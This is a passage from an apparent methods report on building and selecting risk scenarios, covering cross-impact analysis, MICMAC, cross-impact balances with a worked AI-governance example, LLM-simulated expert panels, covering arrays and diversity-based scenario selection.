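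The gap widens quickly with more events. Ten events give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 scenarios, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so 1,023 of them have to be specified. The experts supply 55 numbers, 10 for single events and 45 for pairs, which leaves 968 undetermined. (The 90 conditional judgments add no further information, since the two judgments about a pair must agree.) Asking about every group of three would add only 120 more. Roponen and Salo acknowledge that their own method has this limit when there are many factors.

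The random runs produce a single set of scenario probabilities, but they add an assumption that the experts never made. By multiplying the odds of a third event by one factor for A and another for B, the program treats A as having the same proportional effect on those odds whether or not B has happened. That would be wrong if A and B were the failures of two safeguards that back each other up, because losing one matters little until the other fails too.

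### SMIC's choice of one solution

In the 1970s, J. C. Duperrin and Michel Godet addressed both incoherence and the missing information with a method called SMIC. Godet's colleagues at the French consultancy Sema describe it in Sema's *Prospective et aide à la décision*, a brochure from about 1979 that a French archive catalogues under 2009. Experts give the probability of each event, and its probability if each other event does or doesn't occur. A computer then looks for scenario probabilities $\pi_k$, none negative and all adding up to 1, that come closest to these answers. It minimises

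$$\sum_{i,j}\Big[P(i\mid j)P(j)-\!\!\sum_{k\text{ with }i\text{ and }j}\!\!\pi_k\Big]^2+\sum_{i,j}\Big[P(i\mid\text{not }j)P(\text{not }j)-\!\!\sum_{k\text{ with }i\text{ but not }j}\!\!\pi_k\Big]^2$$

Each bracket compares an expert's answer about a pair with the total probability of the scenarios that match that pair. No set of scenario probabilities can match contradictory answers, so the computer adjusts the answers as little as possible. This is a reasonable way to handle contradictions, although even a small adjustment may move an answer away from the truth.

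The best fit determines the adjusted probabilities of the pairs, but many sets of scenario probabilities match them equally well. SMIC selects the set that gives the most probable scenario the highest possible probability. Sema justifies this choice on the grounds that most experts, when they fill in the questionnaire, have in mind one picture of the future that they consider much more likely than the rest.

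That is a claim about how experts think, and it drastically affects the results. In the example of the three safeguards, no scenario can have a probability above 0.25, and one reaches 0.25 only if the probability of disaster is exactly 0 or 0.25. The rule therefore leaves only those two values, with no way to choose between them, and excludes every value in between, including the one that holds if the safeguards are independent.

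With more events, the rule also gives most scenarios a probability of zero. Sema uses the standard simplex algorithm, which gives non-zero probabilities to at most as many scenarios as there are conditions to satisfy. Ten events give 56 conditions, 55 from the experts and one requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. At least 968 of the 1,024 scenarios therefore get a probability of exactly zero, though no expert called any of them impossible.

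Roponen and Salo's software, by contrast, starts from equal probabilities, so it tends to stay near an even spread wherever the experts have said nothing. They acknowledge that the answer depends on the solver and its starting point. An even spread at least avoids ruling scenarios out, but it is no better supported by evidence than SMIC's concentrated one.

It is safer to report the whole range of probabilities that the judgments allow. Jackson and Lawton had earlier proposed calculating bounds on the probability that several events occur together, instead of using random runs. Salo and colleagues apply this idea to risk by treating each judgment as a constraint and finding the highest and lowest risk that the constraints allow. The system passes if even the highest risk is tolerable. For the three safeguards, a regulator would have to plan for a probability of 0.25.

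They tried this on a planned nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, using nine factors and 1,152 scenarios to bound the probability that radiation doses would exceed a safety threshold. With probabilities for single states only, the upper bound was 0.576. Adding judgments about the factors known to influence one another lowered it only to 0.571. It fell to 0.427 when they also assumed that six of the factors were almost independent of one another. These numbers are illustrative and do not measure the real site's safety. Nearly all the improvement came from the last assumption. Anyone using the method on AI would need good grounds for a similar assumption, because a single cause, such as a stolen password, can defeat several safeguards at once.

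### Ranking factors with MICMAC

Sema's other method, MICMAC, doesn't use probabilities. It belongs to structural analysis, which a Millennium Project handbook chapter, *Structural Analysis*, treats as separate from probabilistic cross-impact matrices. Analysts use it before developing any scenarios, to decide which factors deserve attention. They list the factors and fill in a square matrix $A$, entering 1 where a change in the row's factor would directly change the column's factor, and 0 elsewhere. The sum of a factor's row is the number of factors it influences, and the sum of its column is the number that influence it.

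These sums leave out indirect influence. Suppose export rules for chips directly affect only the number of AI developers, but that number affects competition, salaries and the time spent on testing. Export rules score 1 on direct influence, yet three chains of two steps start from them. Multiplying the matrix by itself counts such chains:

$$(A^2)_{ij}=\sum_k a_{ik}\,a_{kj}$$

Each term is 1 only if factor $i$ influences $k$ and $k$ influences $j$. The matrix $A^3$ counts chains of three steps, and higher powers count longer chains. Analysts rank the factors by their row sums at each power and stop when the order no longer changes, usually at the eighth or ninth power. They rank the column sums in the same way to find the most dependent factors. A factor that ranks high on both is unstable, because any action on it sets off reactions that return to it.

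In 1972 a group at France's atomic energy commission applied this to the future of nuclear power, using 51 factors. Sensitivity to external effects, which Sema connects with public opinion, rose from fifth in the direct ranking to first. A nuclear accident rose from 26th to 15th, and the problem of finding sites from 32nd to 10th. A revolutionary invention fell from 10th to 29th. Sema presents these shifts as foresight because a public debate about nuclear power began around 1975 and slowed the building programme. The case is suggestive, but a firm selling the method chose it after the debate had begun and discusses only four of the 51 factors.

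The calculation also ignores whether an influence makes something better or worse, and how strong it is, so a chain of eight faint influences counts as much as a chain of eight strong ones. Sema warns against taking the ranking literally and recommends using it as a guide to further thought. It also says that filling in the matrix helps, because going through every pair raises questions that nobody would otherwise have asked. The factors still come from interviews, checklists and brainstorming, so the matrix can't reveal a factor that all of these missed.

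A ranking of factors contains no scenarios. At most, a team can use it to choose the columns of a morphological field or the events in a cross-impact study. Thompson (2026), in *A methodology for consistent scenario construction through novel crowdsourcing and advanced impact analysis techniques*, uses a ranking this way in a study that is more about how universities adopt AI than about risk. Thompson first shortens the list of factors with ADVIAN, a relative of MICMAC, and then builds the scenarios with cross-impact balances, which use graded judgments of influence instead of probabilities.

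## How do cross-impact balances find self-consistent combinations?

In cross-impact balances, experts judge only how strongly one state helps or hinders another, and a computer keeps the configurations in which the other states support each chosen state more than its alternatives. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed the method in 2001 and published it in 2006. Critics of earlier cross-impact methods had complained that expert opinion was too weak a basis for complex calculations, so he made the calculation simple enough to check by hand. Weimer-Jehle (2009) restates the method and proves some of its mathematical properties in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*. Most users work on energy, climate and sustainability, and some have used the method to re-analyse published climate scenarios.

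### Adding up the influences

For each state of each factor, the experts score its direct influence on every state of every other factor. The scale usually runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no influence. To test a configuration, the analyst picks out the rows of the matrix that belong to its states and adds up each column. For state $l$ of factor $j$, the total is

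$$\theta_j(l)=\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}(z_i,\,l)$$

where $z_i$ is the state that the configuration gives to factor $i$, and $C_{ij}(z_i,l)$ is the score for that state's influence on $l$. The configuration survives if, for every factor $j$ and every rival state $l$,

$$\theta_j(z_j)\ \ge\ \theta_j(l)$$

A tie counts as a pass. The test is the same as the condition for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own move. The factors correspond to the players and the totals to the payoffs.

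Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores from one state to all the states of another factor add up to zero, since whatever promotes one of those states holds back the others. The calculation works without this, because adding the same number to all those scores changes every total by the same amount, so the same state still has the highest total.

### Eight futures for AI

Take three factors with two states each. Access to advanced models is controlled or open, developers are coordinated or competitive, and safety research keeps pace with the models or lags behind them. The scores are invented:

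| Influence of | on controlled access | on coordinated developers | on safety keeping pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | | +1 | +1 |
| Open access | | −1 | −1 |
| Coordinated developers | +2 | | +2 |
| Competitive developers | −2 | | −2 |
| Safety keeps pace | −1 | +2 | |
| Safety lags | +1 | −2 | |

The −1 for safety keeping pace reflects the idea that good safety research weakens the case for restricting access. The rival state in each column gets the same score with the opposite sign. Since each factor has only two states, one total per column is enough. A positive total favors the state named in the heading, and a negative total favors its rival.

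In the configuration "controlled, competitive, lags", competition contributes −2 to controlled access and lagging safety contributes +1. The total is −1, so open access wins and the configuration fails. These are the results for all eight:

| Configuration | Controlled | Coordinated | Keeps pace | States that lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, coordinated, keeps pace | +1 | +3 | +3 | None |
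| Controlled, coordinated, lags | +3 | −1 | +3 | Coordinated, lags |
| Controlled, competitive, keeps pace | −3 | +3 | −1 | All three |
| Controlled, competitive, lags | −1 | −1 | −1 | Controlled |
| Open, coordinated, keeps pace | +1 | +1 | +1 | Open |
| Open, coordinated, lags | +3 | −3 | +1 | All three |
| Open, competitive, keeps pace | −3 | +1 | −3 | Competitive, keeps pace |
| Open, competitive, lags | −1 | −3 | −3 | None |

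Two survive. In one, developers cooperate, access is controlled and safety keeps pace. In the other, developers race, access is open and safety lags.

Larger matrices also reveal indirect influences. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances each approve of a statement, reject it or are indifferent, which gives 3⁵ = 243 configurations. Two are self-consistent. Either everyone is indifferent, or Nancy and Max approve and the other three reject the statement. Tom and Ray don't influence each other directly, but they hold the same opinion in both configurations because Ray influences Helen, who influences Tom.

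### Best supported is a stricter test than possible

A panel doing a cross-consistency assessment would probably keep all eight configurations in the AI example, because none of the 12 pairs of states is impossible. Cross-impact balances remove six of the eight because each contains at least one state with less support than its rival. Those six could still occur, but the judgments imply pressure on them to change.

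A single inconsistent pair is enough to remove a configuration in morphological analysis, but in cross-impact balances other influences can outweigh a negative score. In the example, safety that keeps pace works against controlled access, yet the two appear together in the first surviving configuration. Even a pair scored −3 can survive, so an analyst who considers a pair impossible has to add a separate rule forbidding it.

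Because the scores add up, the method can rule out some three-way contradictions that striking out pairs can't. One example is the impossible holiday from earlier, a long but cheap stay in an all-inclusive hotel. Suppose a long stay and a hotel each push the price towards "high" by 1, while a short stay and camping each push it towards "low" by 2. A long hotel stay totals 2 towards "high", so the cheap version fails. A long camping trip or a short hotel stay has a net score of 1 towards "low", so the cheap versions of those survive. But the same sums remove every expensive camping trip, even though people do take them. Of the eight combinations of stay, lodging and price, seven are possible, and the method keeps four.

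Weimer-Jehle proves that a cross-impact matrix can reproduce any system with a finite number of states, provided the analyst may add auxiliary factors. Someone who already knew how the system worked could therefore write down such a matrix, but the proof doesn't show that a panel's matrix of direct influences is accurate.

### Changing one judgment

The −2 for the effect of competition on controlled access is easy to dispute. Competing developers might publish their weights to win users, or they might guard them to protect their income. An expert who thinks these two effects cancel out would enter 0. The total for controlled access in a race with lagging safety then changes from −1 to +1. "Open, competitive, lags" drops out, and "controlled, competitive, lags" takes its place. At the intermediate value of −1, the two access states tie and both configurations survive, alongside the cooperative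 one:

| Effect of competition on controlled access | Survivors other than "controlled, coordinated, keeps pace" |
|---|---|
| −2 | Open, competitive, lags |
| −1 | Open, competitive, lags; controlled, competitive, lags |
| 0 | Controlled, competitive, lags |

A risk analyst would prepare for these two races differently. If anyone can download the models, nobody can recall them, and safeguards have to work outside the developer's control, such as making biological materials harder to buy. If a few companies keep the models to themselves, theft and misuse by the companies matter more. An analyst who ran the matrix once and planned only for the combinations that survived would miss one of these dangers because of a two-point judgment that reasonable people dispute.

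The remedy is easy because a computer can redo the sums for every score that a reasonable expert might give. The analyst then keeps any configuration that survives under at least one of them. This check also shows which disagreements the panel needs to resolve. In this example, a two-point change to a single score can alter the list of survivors only if it is one of the four scores for access, so the panel doesn't need to settle a two-point disagreement about any one of the other eight.

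Another safeguard is to keep near misses. Weimer-Jehle measures a configuration's inconsistency by the largest gap between a losing state's total and the winner's. In the original matrix, "controlled, competitive, lags" has a gap of 2 (−1 against +1), and so does "open, coordinated, keeps pace". The other four failures have gaps of 6. Allowing a gap of 2 would double the list to four configurations and include both races from the start.

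Near misses also matter because the method looks for conditions that sustain themselves, while a harmful situation doesn't have to last. A race behind closed doors might give way to open access within two years, but a thief could steal the model weights in one night before then.

### Where the failed configurations lead

Software for the method can also revise a failed configuration. It replaces each losing state with the winner, recalculates the totals and repeats these steps until nothing changes or the sequence begins to cycle. Weimer-Jehle calls this succession. A survivor's weight is the number of starting configurations that end at it, including the survivor itself.

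Weights depend on the rule that sets the order of changes. If all losing states in the AI example change at once, each survivor has a weight of 2, and the other four configurations end up alternating between "controlled, competitive, keeps pace" and "open, coordinated, lags". If only the factor with the largest gap changes at each step, and factors with equal gaps change together, there is no cycle and each survivor has a weight of 4. Weimer-Jehle shows that the choice of rule affects the weights and cycles but never which configurations survive. Some matrices have cycles but no survivors.

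A weight can be read as a probability only if every starting configuration is equally likely, which no expert has claimed. Such a probability would also depend on how finely the analyst divided each factor, since splitting one state into two adds starting configurations that contain it.

### The Polycrisis Core Model

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has applied the method to the whole world. A polycrisis is a set of crises that cause or worsen one another, such as a pandemic, a war and a jump in food prices. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes the world in 2040 with 11 factors. The five social factors are the economy, types of government, world order, inequality and conflict. The other six, which the paper calls material, are energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology. Each factor has three to five states,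 and the 45 states together give 4.05 million configurations. The matrix holds 1,832 scores, one in each direction for 916 pairs of states.

Eleven configurations are self-consistent, or about one in 368,000. The team groups nine of them as "Illiberal Decline", with low growth, high inequality and some form of violent conflict. A tenth, "Mad Max", is a general collapse. The last, the "Hope attractor", combines strong democracy, little violence and breakthroughs in clean energy and farming.

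AI does not appear among the 11 factors or their 45 states. The closest factor is information technology, whose states are limited, managed and unmanaged rollout. All three states appear in the surviving combinations. Managed rollout occurs with international war in two of these combinations and with the Hope attractor in a third. An analyst can't use the model to ask who controls advanced AI or what happens if developers lose control of it.

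None of the survivors includes "great power war", although it is one of the five states for conflict and appears in 810,000 configurations. The judgments in the matrix imply only that such a war would not be part of a stable world order. It could still happen, and a war between nuclear powers could do its damage in a day. Anyone who used the 11 survivors as a list of risks would omit it.

A self-consistent combination is stable in the sense that the world would tend to stay in it after reaching it. Nobody entered a probability of the world reaching it, so Homer-Dixon and colleagues confuse stability with probability when they call these combinations the world's most probable futures because they are stable and persistent.

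For each surviving combination, the published output also gives the smallest margin by which any of its states beat a rival. This margin is 2 for the Hope attractor, 1 for Mad Max and 0 for all nine versions of Illiberal Decline, which means that each of the nine contains at least one state that only tied with a rival. If the software had required an outright winner for every factor, only the Hope attractor and Mad Max would have survived.

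The ties explain why the nine are so alike. A factor's totals depend only on the states of the other factors, so two self-consistent combinations that differ in only one factor must be tied on it. The nine form three pairs and one group of three. Within two of the pairs, the only difference is how much the planet warms. Within the third pair it is the type of government, and within the group of three it is the kind of conflict. Breaking a tie would remove one combination but could leave a nearly identical one, so the general picture of decline is more robust than the count of eleven.

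Errors in the scores would cancel out only in part, although the team expects them to cancel because it thinks they are largely unbiased. Each total is the sum of ten scores, so the gap between two totals depends on twenty. If every score were off by half a point at random, the typical error in a gap would be $0.5\times\sqrt{20}\approx2.2$ points, more than the smallest margin of any survivor. The team says it is testing the model for bias and plans to publish the matrix with a reason for each score, so that others can try their own scores. Until independent groups do so, it is hard to know how much of the list depends on who filled in the matrix.

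*Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) presents a revised version, which again has 11 survivors. The weight of the Hope attractor rose from 11,118 to 51,733, which is still only 1.3 percent of all configurations. The new version changes only the state with the largest gap, and only by moves that the team considers possible, instead of changing all losing states at once. Some scores or totals must have changed as well, because Mad Max now has a different energy state, so the new rule may not account for the whole increase. The calculation supports the claim that the Hope attractor's states reinforce one another according to the team's judgments, which is more modest than Homer-Dixon's claim that the attractor is "neither speculative nor aspirational".

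Weimer-Jehle's experts score the strength of an influence, but the Cascade team scores its confidence that the influence exists. A weak effect that everyone accepts could therefore get a 3, and a strong but doubtful one a 1. A score of 0 can mean that there is no influence, that opposing influences cancel out, or that the team doesn't know. For a new technology, many entries could be 0 because the team doesn't know, and the calculation would treat them as if there were no influence.

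### One language model as five experts

The scores can come from experts, stakeholders or published research, according to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart group where the method originated. Gathering scores from any of these sources takes time. The Cascade team filled in its matrix after 18 months of preliminary work, and a team studying AI might find its factors out of date by then.

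In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on Germany's energy transition up to 2050, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The instructions told the simulated experts to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly, but to reach a single answer on every item. They chose 15 factors with three states each, which gives about 14 million configurations, and filled in 1,890 scores, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The project's transcripts run to more than 250,000 words. Ross and Ross say the approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months.

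They then tested how errors in the matrix would affect the results. In each of 10,000 runs, the program drew every score at random around the panel's figure. The spread ranged from 0.2 points for the highest confidence rating to 1.5 for the lowest, and grew for later years. The program also added random shocks to the matrix and to the totals. This is better than treating each score as exact, and analysts could also do it with human panels.

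The noise test doesn't check whether the scores are right. Random noise imitates independent mistakes, while a language model may make the same mistake in hundreds of cells. The model also supplies its own confidence ratings, so if it is overconfident, the test adds too little noise. One model plays all five experts, so their opinions aren't independent. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, which would help to the extent that the models learned different things.

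Ross and Ross do not report two more basic tests: rerunning the panel to see whether it produces the same matrix, and comparing its scores with those of human experts. Their transcripts let a reader follow the reasoning behind any score, but a well-argued score can still be wrong or change when the panel is run again. Repeating the panel would be easy, since they claim cheap reruns as one of its advantages.

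The nearest evidence comes from a survey about work in security operations centres, where staff monitor an organisation's networks for attacks. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to six professionals and six language models. Each model answered ten times as each of the six professionals, and its answers overlapped only partly between runs. The models' answers agreed weakly with the professionals' answers, and in most cases the measured similarity was zero. The professionals also disagreed widely among themselves, while the models tended towards moderate answers that reflected generic good practice.

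This is weak evidence against using simulated panels for cross-impact work. There were only six people, and the models, which included GPT-4 and two small versions of Llama, are now old. Some questions were about the respondents' own workplaces, such as how far they had deployed AI, and a model can't work that out from a job title and an industry. Cross-impact questions are about general causes, and a model may do better on those. The results are still a reason to test whether a simulated panel gives repeatable answers before relying on it.

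A tendency towards moderate scores could also distort the list of surviving configurations. Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the list, so a judge who shrinks every score by the same proportion would do no harm. But a judge who gives whole numbers and avoids extremes will enter 1 where others would distinguish between 1 and 2. This creates ties, which allow extra configurations to pass the consistency test.

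### Asking a crowd

Thompson argues that conventional scenario panels are slow, small and often dominated by senior decision makers who think alike. Thompson instead recruits human judges through an online questionnaire, advertised on the social network X, that asks about people's backgrounds and screens out those who don't qualify as experts. Those who qualify judge how the states affect one another, and Thompson's software assembles the matrix. Thompson applied this method to the adoption of renewable energy and to AI in universities.

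Recruiting strangers should bring in people whom a panel's organisers would never have met, which helps in finding unfamiliar scenarios. But these recruits can't add missing factors if the questionnaire's author has already fixed the list. Thompson considers only factors that earlier studies have measured and found to matter. That makes sense for studying how universities adopt software, but a study of AI risk that followed the same rule would leave out any danger too new to have been studied.

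Averaging a crowd's answers into a single matrix can also hide a disagreement that matters. Suppose ten people judge the effect of competition on controlled access, and six enter −2 while four enter 0. The average is −1.2, so open access scores slightly higher and the closed race drops off the list, even though it is self-consistent under the score that four of the ten gave. Running the calculation separately for each group and combining the resulting lists would keep both the open and the closed race.

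## How can a few scenarios be chosen from thousands of consistent ones?

Ruling out impossible pairs can still leave thousands of configurations, as it did with Kempf's holidays, so somebody has to pick a handful to write up as scenarios. Any rule for picking them favours some quality, such as likelihood or variety, and discards configurations that lack it. A risk analyst needs to know what the discarded configurations have in common.

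### Cut-offs for probability and consequence

Planners of nuclear waste repositories must consider what could happen underground over many thousands of years. They start from a catalogue of "features, events and processes". The NRC's examples include the geological setting, the deterioration of engineered barriers, and how those barriers interact with natural ones. Analysts screen the catalogue entry by entry, combine the remaining entries into scenarios, and model how much radiation would escape in each.

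Federal rules set the threshold for the planned US repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. An early version of *Limits on performance assessments* required the Department of Energy to leave out anything with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring within 10,000 years of disposal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) puts the threshold at one chance in 100 million per year. This is the same rate, but it also works for longer periods, and comes to about one chance in 100 over a million years. For groundwater protection and for people accidentally drilling into the site, the early version excluded events with up to one chance in 10 over the 10,000 years. The department may also leave out likelier events if they wouldn't significantly change the results.

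A fixed threshold prevents endless arguments about remote possibilities, but what it excludes depends on how analysts divide those possibilities into catalogue entries. An earthquake with three chances in 10,000 has to stay in. If the analysts divide it into four equally likely kinds, each has 0.75 chances in 10,000 and all four drop out. Excluded entries also add up. A thousand independent ones, each with one chance in 20,000, have about a 5 percent chance of producing at least one event.

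Screening by consequence can also miss failures that matter only in combination. If two safeguards back each other up, losing one may change nothing, even though losing both would be a disaster. An analyst who tests entries one at a time would therefore screen out both losses.

The main obstacle with AI is a lack of evidence. By the 3/*T* rule, showing from experience alone that an event's probability is below one in 100 million per year would take 300 million years without the event. Geologists can study rocks that old, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems, so a cut-off this low would mostly remove the scenarios a panel found hard to believe.

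### Six cases that contain every pair

Software testers can't run every combination of settings either, and they rarely know in advance which ones will fail. Many use a covering array, a list of cases in which every pair of states from different factors appears at least once. The US standards institute NIST defines a more general version that covers every combination of $t$ of these states, where $t$ is the array's strength.

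Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 configurations and 180 pairs of states. These six configurations contain all 180 pairs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Case | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | F9 | F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
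| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column has three ones in the five rows below the row of zeros. There are exactly ten ways to arrange three ones in five rows, and each column uses a different arrangement. Any two columns therefore contain all four pairs of answers. Case 1 gives no with no. Since 3 + 3 is more than 5, both columns have a one in at least one shared row, which gives yes with yes. Since the columns differ but have the same number of ones, each has a one in some row where the other has a zero, which gives the two mixed pairs.

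The same construction works for any number of cases $N$ above three. As Dwyer and Stevens (2022), in *Covering arrays*, give it, the number of yes/no factors it can handle is

$$k=\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}$$

For yes/no factors, seven cases are enough to include every combination of values for any two of 15 factors. Eight are enough for 35 factors, and nine for 56. The EU Code has 37 risk sources, so nine of the 137 billion possible configurations would cover every pair. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* reports that Kleitman and Spencer, and independently Katona, proved that no smaller arrays exist for pairs of yes/no factors.

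Factors with more states need more cases. The misuse table with four factors of three states each had 81 configurations and 54 pairs of states. Each case contains only six pairs (Moura, *Combinatorial Testing and Covering Arrays*), so at least nine cases are needed to cover all 54, and nine are enough. For most larger tables nobody knows the minimum, but programs can find arrays small enough to use.

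Impossible pairs complicate the search. If a panel decided that F1 and F2 couldn't both be "yes", cases 2 and 3 would be invalid, and other cases would have to cover the remaining pairs from those two. The program would then have to search only the consistent configurations, and it might need more than six cases.

### How many factors does a failure need?

Covering every pair is a good strategy only if most failures depend on one or two factors. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was set to zero metres and its flow to less than 2.2 litres a minute. Either setting alone was harmless, but any test that combined them would have exposed the fault.

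Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) reported in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that software failures in several fields came from combinations of relatively few conditions. They argued that if no failure needs more than $n$ factors, testing every combination of $n$ states is nearly as good as testing everything, at least for software that doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events. Moura cites research in which testing all pairs could reveal 70 percent of faults and testing all triples 90 percent, while finding every fault took combinations of six. Pairs were enough for all but three of 109 medical devices recalled in the United States (97 percent). According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all of the software failures in thousands of reports involved six factors or fewer.

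The share for pairs ranges from 50 to 97 percent across investigations, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*. The figures also cover only faults that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A failure that requires particular values of eight yes/no factors occurs in only one of 256 configurations, so it could go unreported for years. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, found that more elusive bugs tend to involve more factors. Some of these factors are indirect, such as conditions in the surrounding system, and combinatorial tests find such bugs reliably only if the indirect factors are present during the test.

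The six cases above form a pairwise array, which can miss combinations of three factors. F1, F6 and F9 are one of 30 trios, out of 120 possible, that are never all "yes" in the same case. If a disaster required three particular safeguards to fail together, there would be a one in four chance that none of the six cases contained it. Covering every three-way combination of ten yes/no factors takes twelve cases, which is still few enough to read.

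Engineers also use covering arrays to test automated vehicles, combining road layouts, weather and the behaviour of other traffic. They can run each case in a simulator and see whether the car crashes. Someone choosing AI scenarios usually has no such simulator, so a person has to read each case and recognise the danger in it. That may be hard when a case combines many factors. In the array above, every case after the first has six of the ten factors at "yes". In a nine-case array for the EU Code's 37 sources, the cases other than the all-zero one would average about 23 sources each. A reader might find an obvious catastrophe in such a case and miss a less obvious one that depends on only two of the sources.

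### Choosing scenarios that differ

Another approach is to look for configurations that are as unlike one another as possible. The simplest measure of distance between two configurations is the number of factors on which they differ. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, use a score for a whole set of scenarios that they take from Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*:

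$$D=(1-w)\,d_{\min}+w\,d_{\text{mean}}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the distance between the two closest scenarios in the set, $d_{\text{mean}}$ is the average over all pairs of scenarios, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

With three yes/no factors, any two members of the set 000, 011, 101, 110 differ on two factors, so $D$ = 2. The average distance in the set 000, 001, 110, 111 is also 2, so an average alone would not distinguish between the two sets. But the second set contains two pairs that differ on only one factor, which lowers its score to 1.5 when $w$ = 0.5. The first set also happens to contain all 12 pairs of states, while the second misses two because its first two factors always match.

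A computer can try every possible set of scenarios if the list of consistent ones is short. For longer lists, it needs a way to search without trying every set. *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (Tietje, 2005) presents several methods for choosing a set, including one that uses a distance measure for whole sets. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) describes a search meant to work even if people disagree about how to define the factors or what counts as different.

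Mason-D'Croz, Vervoort and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-factor, multi-state, multi-model scenarios*, used that tool to study food and climate in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam. Thirty people from government, business, universities and elsewhere met in 2013 and built a table of four factors: investment in farming, law enforcement and regional cooperation, land degradation, and markets. The table gave 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 configurations, and 21 passed a pairwise consistency check. There are 5,985 ways to choose four scenarios from 21. The software proposed six diverse scenarios, and the participants voted for four of them.

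The four chosen scenarios include every state in the table but only 21 of its 37 pairs of states. The participants may have judged some of the missing pairs impossible. Weak enforcement occurs in just one scenario, together with severe land degradation and unregulated markets. If a policy fails in that scenario, planners can't tell from the four scenarios which of those conditions was responsible.

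The largest reduction came before the software was used. The participants had listed nearly 150 factors, merged them into 34, and voted for the four that seemed most relevant and uncertain. Even with only two states each, 34 factors would have given 17 billion configurations. The other 30 factors were added later as details in the stories, but were not used in the search for diverse scenarios.

Choosing scenarios by distance can also give a poor selection within the table. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, object that methods like Tietje's and Lord's may leave out some states. For example, if an analyst numbers the states low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, choosing the most distant values favours the extremes, and "medium" may never appear.

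Their own method guarantees that every state appears. Experts rate each pair of states from −3 to +3 for consistency, and a program averages the ratings in each configuration and keeps perhaps the 10,000 with the highest averages. From these it selects the fewest configurations that together include every state. If several sets are equally small, it chooses the one whose lowest-rated configuration has the highest average. In an example about an electricity company, it chooses a set with an average rating of 2.33 over one with an average of 2.42, because the lowest-rated configuration in the second set averages only 2.

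They applied the method to Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which plans for disruptions to essential supplies. Ten factors with four states each gave about a million configurations, and the program kept the 10,000 most consistent. Four configurations would have been enough to include all 40 states. The organisation wanted five, including some combinations that were not necessarily among the 10,000, so the team chose the final set by hand with an interactive map.

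A set of configurations that includes every state can still leave out most pairs of states. The Finnish table has 720 pairs, and each configuration contains 45, so five configurations can contain at most 225 pairs, or 31 percent. Covering all the pairs would take at least 16 configurations, because any two four-state factors have 16 pairs between them and each configuration contains only one of those. The initial filter is a bigger problem for risk analysis, because keeping the most consistent 1 percent favours futures in which everything fits together. Accidents often begin with a mismatch, such as a capable system in an organisation where nobody is able to supervise it.

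Diversity is still useful for checking a finished set. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, measured the storylines behind emissions scenarios of the UN's climate panel and found that they could have been more diverse. They worried about sets in which every scenario stays close to business as usual, which is hard to notice when reading one scenario at a time. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, later rated six global sets as fairly good, but found that covering more of the possible futures tends to bring in redundant scenarios.

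### Grouping similar configurations

Clustering groups similar configurations, and an analyst then takes one from each group, often the most typical. Johansen did something similar, less formally, when he sorted Norway's twelve surviving threats into six classes. In *An exploration and evaluation framework for climate change mitigation scenarios*, Beath, Mittal and colleagues (2025) compare scenarios on seven dimensions, including economic feasibility and fairness between regions, and use clusters to pick examples with contrasting scores. Their comparison can also reveal gaps in the published scenarios.

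Clustering works well for summarising what a list mostly contains. It is riskier for finding dangers, because an unusual configuration usually ends up in a large group whose representative looks nothing like it. The analyst also chooses the number of groups, and a different number can change which configurations people read.

Maps have a similar weakness. Seeve and Vilkkumaa plotted their 10,000 Finnish configurations on a plane, but the plane captured only about 31 percent of the variation among them. Two of the final five configurations looked closer together than they were, because most of their differences lay in dimensions the map didn't show. To compensate, the software lists the states of any point the user clicks on.

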